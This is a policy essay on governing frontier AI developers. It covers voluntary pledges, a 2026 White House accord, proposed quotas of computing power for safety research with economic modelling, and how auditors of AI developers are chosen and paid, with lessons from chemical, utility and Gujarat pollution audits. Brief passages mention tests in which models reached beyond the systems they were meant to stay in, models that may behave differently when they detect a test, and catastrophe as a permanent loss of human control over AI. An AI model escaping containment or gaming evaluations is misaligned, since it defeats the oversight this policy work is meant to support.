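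The rise in 2024 partly supports a light-touch approach. The researchers asked developers to submit information for that edition, and some developers published details they had not disclosed before. Public scoring can therefore draw out information without a legal duty. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers had revised the indicators and the set of companies had changed. The index also measures openness rather than safety, so a developer can earn more points by fully describing weak safeguards than by keeping strong ones secret.

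Developers can withdraw voluntary pledges that become burdensome, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause development. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework since 2023, had committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

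A reasonable argument for the change is that a developer that stops while its rivals continue loses ground, and the public may be no safer. By the same reasoning, pledges by individual firms are probably least reliable when competition is intense, which is also when a pause would set a firm back the most. The change does not show that Anthropic became less careful, and nobody can know whether it would have paused under the old policy. But Anthropic could withdraw the promise on its own authority, and OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research had the same weakness. SB 53 would not have preserved either promise, since it lets developers amend their frameworks.

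Pledges can still make later laws easier to pass. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes that new legislation increasingly includes such documents in its reporting requirements. SB 53 does this. Lawmakers might have found it harder to require frameworks if no developer had written one.

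### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

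The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop models from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that problems are fixed
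- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The promise about hacking responds to recent events. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that before the signing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the systems they were supposed to stay in. The signing companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

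The external auditor is the accord's main advance on the 2023 commitments, which included outside testing of models but not an audit of the company's controls. However, the government does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree on the scope of the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave its most serious risks out of the audit. The accord does leave these points out, though Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules.

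None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything, and the auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. All six companies could keep every promise and the public might still learn nothing about their models, even though the text presents the controls as a way to give the public confidence.

No one can enforce the accord because it is not a law or regulation and gives no authority the power to inspect or punish. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for a breach, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). A breach would also be hard to identify, because the companies promise "robust" controls without defining the term. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall complained that they can "define what counts as safety". A company that falsely told customers it had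 passed an audit might face a deception claim under ordinary consumer law, but the accord would offer no remedy if a company openly abandoned the audits.

Companies can also decline to sign. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments.

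Wang and colleagues had concluded from those earlier commitments that pledges should be precise, fit each company's role in the industry, and let the public verify the results. The accord is somewhat more precise about who inside a company is responsible for safety. It has made little progress on the other two points, since Nvidia, mainly a chip maker, accepted the same terms as OpenAI, and it has no provision for public reporting.

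The government has since begun to follow up. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports. On December 3 members of the task force met the companies and set dates for some of the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

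| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | December 31, 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 (a date the companies "will aim" for) |

These dates make the accord easier to check. An outsider can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor, but will not learn from the answer what the auditor is allowed to examine. The auditors may also start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and the companies will set those standards.

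### What happened in the chemical industry

AI pledges are too recent to show what voluntary promises achieve over a decade or more, but the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme has a longer record. American chemical companies adopted it in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with local communities. For more than a decade, the programme did not require them to have an outside auditor certify their compliance.

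King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program*, compared the pollution of the program's members and non-members between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal register of factories' toxic releases, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. Because large plants pollute more, they compared each plant's pollution with the amount expected for its size and industry. They found no evidence that membership led firms to improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than non-members.

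In this comparison, companies may have joined because they already expected trouble reducing their pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect a plant's pollution. They estimated that between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference was equal to between three and four years of the usual decline.

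The estimate is valid only if the chosen factors have no other link to pollution, which the data cannot fully prove. But two studies with different methods found no environmental benefit. A likely explanation is that members enjoyed the programme's good reputation whether or not they followed its codes.

The same programme seems to have worked much better against accidents. In a companion study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while most of the harm from air pollution falls on the neighbours. If AI developers respond in the same way, pledges will do least to prevent harm to people outside the company.

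Researchers could test Responsible Care only because a law already required factories to report their chemical releases, whether or not they had joined the programme. Wang and colleagues had no such mandatory reports for AI and had to rely on what companies chose to publish. A basic reporting duty can therefore make a voluntary programme more credible, because outsiders can see whether its members do better than non-members.

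### When self-regulation works

Companies are more likely to keep their promises when a regulator is watching. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to looking for their own violations and reporting them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which offered reduced penalties in return. Short and Toffel examined which of these plants went on to comply better.

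Plants were more likely to follow through on their pledges when regulators were already monitoring them and their competitors heavily. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, so pledges seem to work least well on the firms that most need to change.

Plants were more likely to keep their commitment to self-regulate if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions, perhaps because firms that volunteer under direct pressure are mainly trying to satisfy the regulator. Steadily inspecting the whole industry therefore appears to support self-regulation better than threatening individual firms to make them sign up. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement. They studied plants that already had binding pollution limits, so their results are weak evidence about industries where a pledge is the only rule.

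Their earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), gives some support to the argument about candour. Plants were more likely to report their own violations to the EPA if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and also if they received immunity for what they disclosed. Ball's safe harbor and the legal protections proposed for AI incident reports both rely on immunity. On this evidence, they would work better alongside inspections or other enforcement.

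The White House Accord has no inspectors, but its signatories may also have to comply with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, and large frontier developers in Illinois will have to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. If the companies keep the accord's promises, these laws may be part of the reason. British television after 2003 is a test of what happens when broadcasters still have commitments to the public but the regulator has lost much of its power to enforce them.

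## Duties to carry out and publish safety research

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act do not require a minimum amount of safety research. A developer could comply with the state laws by accurately describing a very small research programme. Some proposals would require the research itself, by regulating how much effort developers make, what they publish or what they pay.

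### Three ways to require research

Duties to support safety research differ in the choices they leave to the firm. A duty to spend requires a firm to devote a fixed share of its budget or computing power to this research. A duty to publish requires it to release whatever results it has. A levy collects money from firms and pays others to do the research.

| Duty | What the law fixes | What the firm still chooses | Cheapest way to comply |
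|---|---|---|---|
| Spend | The amount of effort | Topics, staff, methods, and whether outsiders see the results | Count existing work as safety research |
| Publish | The release of results, and perhaps code | How much research to do, and on what | Do less of the research it would have to publish |
| Levy | The payment | Whether to help the researchers, for example with access to its models | Pay and do nothing else |

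The study described earlier costs $10 million and would save each of five developers $4 million. If the law required each developer to spend $2 million on safety research, they might run five small projects instead of the large study, unless they pooled their money. A duty to publish would produce nothing, because nobody would have done the study. A levy of $2 million on each developer would pay for the study and leave each one $2 million ahead, and the public would gain $30 million.

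Under a levy, the body that distributes the money may choose projects badly, and outside researchers may lack access to the most capable models, which are often the ones they need to study.

Insurance could fund safety research somewhat as a levy would. Trout notes that insurers in other industries have sometimes funded safety research and promoted safer technology. He favours a single specialized insurer for catastrophic AI risks, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. It could fund shared research from premiums, and it would have a reason to choose useful projects because it would pay for accidents. But Trout also describes critics' examples of insurers that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged superficial compliance.

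### From OpenAI's pledge to a proposed quota

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI that is far more capable than people to do what its developers intend. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, counts this pledge among the commitments that came before the current proposals.

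OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024, after its two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to the amount OpenAI promised. The pledge included no public accounting, so outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it.

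OpenAI's pledge covered only computing power secured by mid-2023, so even if the company had kept it in full, the pledged amount would have shrunk as a share of its total computing power. If a developer's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the original amount would be only 1.25% of the total four years later. A quota set as a share of current computing power would grow with the company.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Suppose a developer uses 50% of its computing power to improve its models, 5% to do safety research and 45% to serve customers. If its research budget is measured in computing power, the developer would have to raise safety's share of all its computing power from 5% to about 18%. Actual spending appears to be far below a third. Gan cites an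 estimate by Anthropic that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in one week of 2026. "Ethical use" is a broad category, so a firm could meet the target with work that has little to do with catastrophic risk.

The most detailed proposal came in August 2026, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group, which forecasts AI development, suggests two minimum shares of each frontier company's computing power:

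- 70% to run models for outside customers
- 25% for safety research that the company publishes, or for donation to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety.

The remaining 5% could go to making models more capable. The main purpose is to slow the development of dangerous capabilities, and the extra safety research would use some of the computing power this frees. The group credits AI researcher Evan Hubinger with the idea for the safety minimum and describes all its proposals as tentative.

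The customer minimum would be a large change for at least one company. Gan infers from Anthropic's financial statements that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026. A company could use the customer share for its own research, for instance by having an outside firm generate training data with its models and then buying that data. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data.

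Outside auditors with extensive access to each company would check the shares. The AI Futures Project considers this less open to political abuse than a limit based on experts' judgments of risk, because the same percentages would apply to every company and a breach would be easier to prove. But it admits that most of the extra time from fixed percentages would come while models are still relatively weak, when it is less valuable than it would be later. It would prefer a well-run system of risk limits, although it doubts that such limits would reward long-term safety research.

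IFP, a think tank, proposes incentives instead of requiring companies to devote a fixed share of their resources to safety research. If automated AI research passed a threshold for severe risk, the incentives would give companies a reason to move resources from the risky work into safety research or wider use of existing models. This would cost less than a permanent quota if the danger never arrived. But it would produce no additional safety research before the threshold, and such research can take years to show benefits.

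### What counts as safety research

A duty to spend on safety research depends on telling that research from other work, but many projects are both. Suppose a developer called Cedar uses 60% of its computing power to serve customers, 35% to improve its models and 5% for safety research. A new law requires 25% for safety. Cedar's work on improving its models already includes a project to stop its model from inventing facts, which uses 20% of its total computing power. The project makes the model more reliable and should also increase sales.

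Cedar moves the project from model improvement to safety in its accounts. It now reports 25% for safety and 15% for improving models, so it meets the quota without adding any research. The accounts may still be truthful, since a model that invents fewer facts is safer in some respects.

An auditor could try several tests, none of which works well:

- **Purpose.** Cedar's engineers can truthfully say that they want to make the model safer, even if the sales department wants the project more.
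- **Effect.** Nobody knows how much a project will improve safety until it is finished, and often not even then.
- **A split.** If half the project counts, Cedar has reached 15% and owes another 10%. But Cedar can argue for 80%, and the auditor has no principled way to choose the figure.
- **What Cedar would have done anyway.** This is the right question for a law meant to produce extra research, but the best evidence is Cedar's own plans, which it can write with the quota in mind.

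Firms will find it easiest to meet a loosely defined quota for safety research by relabeling work they already have a commercial reason to do, so the quota would add least to the research that the market neglects.

As a remedy, the AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish, by default, the results and code from all work done with the safety share, with approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the benefit. Auditors would mainly need to check that the company had published the work.

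A duty to publish makes relabelling existing work as safety research more expensive, but doesn't always prevent it. Suppose the reliability project is worth $30 million to Cedar if it stays secret and $8 million if rivals can copy it. Relabelling then costs Cedar $22 million. If moving 20% of its computing power into new safety research would cost $40 million in lost business, Cedar will still relabel. The public would get a useful study but no additional research. Cedar would start new work only if publishing the project would cost it more than $40 million.

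Having to publish everything may also make the research less useful, because a company might keep its best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The AI Futures Project would let researchers ask auditors for further redactions, as long as the company still published any advance in capability. It would start the minimum at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used it all to make models more capable, and raise it towards 25% once the rules seemed to work. It also considers keeping the research private and having auditors judge whether it is about safety, which brings back the problem of classifying research.

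Developers don't yet keep the records that any of these approaches would need. According to Gan, Anthropic says it assesses its computing power "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its 6% estimate relied on staff labelling one week's work as best they could. A firm could also meet a quota by running the same tests thousands of times, though if it published the results, other researchers could at least see that it had learned nothing new.

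### Where the computing power would come from

Any computing power that a quota moves into safety research must come from serving customers or from developing more capable models. Gan, an economist, built a mathematical model to compare these two sources. In the model, a regulator divides one developer's computing power among the three uses to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator can reduce service to customers only by a certain amount, and it can't delay any advance in capability by more than 12 months, because a rival might otherwise overtake the developer.

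The model covers a period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. Three assumptions matter most:

- Capability advances with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, so halving that share slows progress to about 71% of its previous pace. Because total computing power doubles every six months, an 18-month period would lengthen by only 4.1 months.
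- Half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with its square root. For a safety share *s*, the speed of learning relative to a 5% share is 0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s* ÷ 5%). Doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it to 25% speeds it up by about 62%.
- What researchers learn reduces the danger from all later models by the same proportion, so early research protects more.

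Gan takes the starting risk, a 75% chance of catastrophe, from an example by the AI Futures Project. The results therefore show what follows from that group's judgments and are not forecasts. In the two alternatives below, customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the period, or about two months of service.

| Policy | Safety research | Customers | More capable models | Chance of catastrophe |
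|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 5% | 45% | 50% | 75% |
| Constant higher share for safety | 14.8% | 35.2% | 50% | 58% |
| Same cost to customers, with most safety research early | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The remainder | 50% | 51% |

If the starting risk is 25%, the last policy reduces it to 14%. Early research does better partly because it protects against more of the danger still to come, and partly because customers lose less while models are weaker and computing power is scarcer. This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to start at 5% and increase the share slowly, unless the trial period comes before the dangerous one. Otherwise, the government would still be testing its definitions when research was most valuable.

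Whether all the computing power for safety research should come from customers depends on what happens when the work on more capable models ends. If customers can immediately use the computing power this frees, they lose more from a delay in that work than from giving up computing power now. If they can't, they lose less from the delay. In Gan's main scenario, the threshold is whether customers can use 63.5% of all computing power when the work ends.

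The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power, because taking a little from such a large share causes less delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that, on those figures, extra safety research should come at the expense of capability work. However, the 73% includes free users and other internal uses, so the research share could be below 64%. The result also depends on Gan's assumption about how quickly extra service loses value to customers.

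The model assumes that the developer obeys and that the regulator can see how the developer uses its computing power. Cedar's relabelling breaks the second assumption. If a developer reported a 14.8% safety share but had only renamed existing work, the model's chance of catastrophe would stay at 75%.

### When safety research also makes models more capable

Even honest safety research can make models more capable. For example, a better way to find out why a model fails may help engineers build a stronger one. Gan tests this across 13 possible versions of how safety research works, with the regulator choosing fixed shares before knowing which version applies.

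In the ten versions where safety research doesn't advance capability, the regulator's lack of information makes little difference. The chosen shares bring risk within 0.28 percentage points of the lowest level that an informed regulator could reach with a similar rule. When safety research does advance capability, the gap can be much larger, at 5.9 points in one of the main cases. This research speeds up development and improves service, so customers lose less from the policy than expected. An informed regulator would take this into account and call for more safety research.

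In that case, knowing whether safety work advances capability would remove the 5.9-point gap, while knowing whether it was unusually unproductive would not reduce the gap. So auditors who study what a project contributes to capability could help set the right quota as well as catch evasion, but this result assumes that they can learn this for free and without error.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a closely related model to test a "safety floor", a minimum share of computing power for safety research, taken entirely from the share that serves customers. Work on more capable models therefore isn't delayed. The floor lowers the chance of catastrophe by 29.1 percentage points in the main scenario, but by only 7.4 points if safety research is a quarter as productive. If a fifth of the safety computing power also advances capability, the reduction is 27.7 points, so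 this overlap weakens the floor's effect much less than the drop in productivity does.

If safety research achieves nothing, the floor leaves the risk unchanged and customers lose some service for no benefit. A policy close to the AI Futures Project's example, with 25% for safety and 7.7% for capability, reduces risk by 58.6 points in the main scenario, twice as much as the floor. But if safety research achieves nothing, that policy raises risk by 5.4 points, because slower development leaves dangerous models in use for longer at each stage. The floor is therefore the more cautious choice for a government that doubts the research will work. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, so neither figure should determine the size of a quota.

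### How competition affected research by electric utilities

American electric utilities show what can happen to shared research when competition arrives. For most of the twentieth century they were local monopolies, and regulators let them recover research costs through the prices they charged. A utility could therefore pay for research that helped the whole industry and not lose customers. Many contributed to the Electric Power Research Institute, which they shared.

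In the 1990s lawmakers began to open the industry to competition, and a utility that paid for shared research risked having higher costs than rivals that did not. Research spending fell sharply in the middle of the decade, before most customers could choose another supplier, so utilities seem to have cut it to prepare for competition.

California replaced part of this research with research funded by a levy on customers' electricity bills. The state's 1996 law opening the electricity market created the levy, and some of the money went to a public-interest energy research programme run by the California Energy Commission. Customers of the state's large private utilities paid the levy even if they bought power from someone else, so a supplier could not gain an advantage by refusing to fund research. The levy still depended on political support, and the Legislature let it lapse at the end of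 2011. The state's utilities regulator then created a replacement.

AI developers already compete and have no guaranteed way to recover research costs, so their voluntary safety research is probably more exposed than the utilities' was. A quota on every domestic developer would reduce the disadvantage of doing more safety research than a rival, though not against foreign companies the law doesn't cover. A levy would do the same without the need to classify each firm's projects. According to Gan, the economist Charles Jones has raised the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, to pay for safety research. Researchers funded this way would still need access to the developers' models, which the tax would not give them.

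## How the output is checked

Under California's SB 53, developers report on their own models, so someone has to discover that a statement is false before the state can penalize the developer for it. A report can also be misleading even if all its numbers are correct.

### How a safety report can mislead

Suppose a developer called Dogwood promises in its safety framework not to release any model that scores above 50% on a test of how well it can help with biological weapons. The framework does not say how to run the test. With one attempt at each question and no tools, Dogwood's new model scores 35%. With web search and ten attempts, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do, it scores 60%.

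Dogwood could run only the weaker version of the test, or run both and report only the 35%. Omitting the other result might break the ban on misleading statements, but readers would have no reason to suspect that result existed.

The 35% could also be the score of a different model. If Dogwood tests its model in March, keeps training it until May and releases the May version, the published score is accurate for the March version, which no customer will use.

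Dogwood can then redact details of the test to protect public safety, which may be reasonable. But readers can't tell whether a redaction hides instructions for an attacker or an embarrassing score.

Finally, the report may go unread. SB 53 doesn't require Dogwood to send it to any agency, and someone who uses the model to draft emails has little reason to open it.

A checker needs different access to catch each of these faults:

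| Fault | What a checker needs |
|---|---|
| Selective testing | The model itself, with the tools and settings that the developer's own safety staff can use |
| Omitted results | Records of every test, including abandoned ones, and private conversations with staff |
| A test on a different version | Proof of which version the developer tested and which it released, or the chance to repeat the test on the released one |
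| Excessive redaction | The unredacted report |
| A report that nobody reads | An official who has to review it and can demand answers |

An evaluator with only a customer's access to the released model might catch some selective testing but would never find the omitted 60%. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluation. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), the signers want companies to let in several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety employees.

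### Why it matters who hires the auditor

Even an auditor with full access may hesitate to report what it finds if the firm it audits chose it and pays it. It could lose its next contract over a harsh report, and a reputation for leniency could bring it new clients. These incentives can affect the result even if neither side proposes anything improper.

Bond ratings are the usual warning against letting companies choose and pay those who check them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds could shop around for the agency that would rate them most favourably. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have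 more business at stake.

AI evaluators describe a similar pressure. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers will keep working with them. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. These accounts are more credible because evaluators have something to lose by admitting to the pressure, but they don't prove that anyone has softened a report.

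Much of this pressure comes from access more than money. An accountant who loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies, but very few companies develop frontier models. If one of them withdraws access, even an evaluator that never took a fee may be unable to study that company's most capable models.

The letter's signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, would go further and have companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. Anthropic has endorsed that idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

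### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a common pool, along with other changes, on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost about $800. Some auditors probably reported measurements they hadn't taken. The regulator considered the reports unreliable, so its review of them was mostly a formality.

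The researchers and the regulator randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for the 2009 and 2010 audits. In one group, 240 plants kept the existing system. The other 233 had new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
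3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" usually took place within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

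Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, to find out how accurate ordinary audits were.

The auditors' reports were very inaccurate. Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, including 73% that were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

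The new rules reduced false readings of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on recruiting more honest auditors. Some misreporting remained. For airborne particles, auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, while the back-checks found 14%.

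A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was small and statistically insignificant.

Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It usually threatened closure or cut off utilities when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but rarely did so for small violations, so an honest report was most likely to bring punishment for the worst polluters.

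The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that accuracy pay helped, because auditors reported much more pollution once it began. Random assignment and back-checks probably depended on each other, since an auditor who relies on clients for future work has a reason to stay lenient even if someone occasionally repeats the measurements. The study lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

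### What would work for AI

Gujarat's back-checks were possible because a smokestack reading has an agreed true value. The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Two competent people using the same equipment at about the same time should have got similar readings, so large differences in one direction suggested that an auditor was misreporting.

Many AI evaluations have no such value. An auditor who obtains Dogwood's 35% and a back-checker who obtains its 60% may both be honest, because they gave the model different tools and numbers of attempts. Gujarat's pay formula would still penalize the auditor. Auditors might then copy whatever methods they expected the back-checker to use, including poor ones.

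A regulator could make the scores comparable by specifying the tools and the number of attempts in advance. The scores might still be a poor guide to danger, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Two auditors could then agree exactly on a score that doesn't reflect what the model does for customers. Factories could cheat in a similar way because they knew the audit date in advance and could run their pollution controls only on that day. A model, however, may recognize a test without advance notice.

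Other parts of a safety report do have true answers. A back-checker can establish whether:

- the developer tested the same version that it released
- the published summary includes every relevant test
- the developer carried out the steps its framework promises
- a fixed test, repeated under the same conditions, gives a similar score.

Paying evaluators for accuracy could work for these questions. For disputed judgments, such as whether a model is too dangerous to release, having several evaluators publish their methods and reasons would be better than rewarding them for agreeing.

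Random assignment and central payment don't require a true value to check against, so they should transfer more easily to AI. The main difficulty is the small number of developers. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so no auditor depended heavily on one plant. An auditor of AI developers could expect to be assigned the same company again soon. Auditors would also need time to learn how each company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive, but longer assignments give auditor and company more time to become close.

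Central payment would not remove the pressure Saurous described either, because evaluators would still depend on developers for access. Plants in the experiment had to use the auditor assigned to them. AI developers would need a similar duty to accept an assigned evaluator, and to provide the same access after a critical report as before.

### Who will check AI developers

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires audits, starting in 2028. The Paypers (2026) describes these as compliance audits, which limits what they can achieve when developers write their own frameworks. Birch, the developer that promised only to consider outside testing where it judged such testing useful, could pass every year without any outside testing. An audit would still catch a developer that broke a firmer promise.

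California has started by regulating the auditors. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which both concern audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits in California. They may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), each report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, what the company should fix, and whether it followed its own safety standards. The auditor gives this report to the company, according to CalMatters'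 *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. The state will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and it must create procedures for suspending or removing them. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows a company to pay the organization that assesses it, but the payment must be at reasonable market rates and can't depend on the result. A developer therefore can't pay more for a favourable report than for a critical one, but the payment rules don't stop it from responding to a critical report by hiring a different organization the next year.

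A developer's main legal incentive to use these auditors is weaker than the safe harbor Ball proposed. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier version of the law, described by the California State Assembly, would also have created an AI standards and safety commission, but the final law omits it.

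New York has chosen to build its own evaluator, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state office that oversees the RAISE Act review developers' frameworks, so at least one expert will read them. It has $55 million in donations and capital, so it should depend less on developers' fees than a commercial auditor does. But the RAISE Act does not list access to models among its required outputs, so the centre may need developers' cooperation to test anything they have not released.

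The most extensive access so far comes from voluntary promises. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators inside a company are well placed to discover omitted results because they can talk to the people who ran the tests and may hear about a result before anyone decides whether to publish it. They are also especially exposed to the soft pressure Saurous described, because they work beside the staff they assess and the company can end the arrangement. How much the public learns will depend on the terms each company agrees with its evaluators, including whether the company can block publication.

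### California's November 2026 proposals

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered faster work on both. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and set up the auditor register by December 1, 2027. Newsom also asked for advice on whether developers should have independent auditors on site and whether outsiders should verify their safety filings (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

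The advice came on November 18 in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report Newsom's office developed with four outside experts. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. Testing at each stage would make it harder for Dogwood to present a March result as if it described the May model. Auditors could also check the company against state standards, which would be firmer than promises it wrote for itself.

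Under the proposals, verification organizations would need a state licence, which they could lose if they were not independent or competent enough. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors. This would be unusual, since in every market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited firm hired its auditor directly.

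Under the proposals, developers would still pay their auditors. One recommendation would add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors and use the money for CalCompute, a public computing service. If audits stayed voluntary, the surcharge would discourage companies from buying them, so it makes more sense alongside a duty to be audited. Having the state assign auditors would matter more than who pays them, because a company that can't choose its auditor gains little influence by paying.

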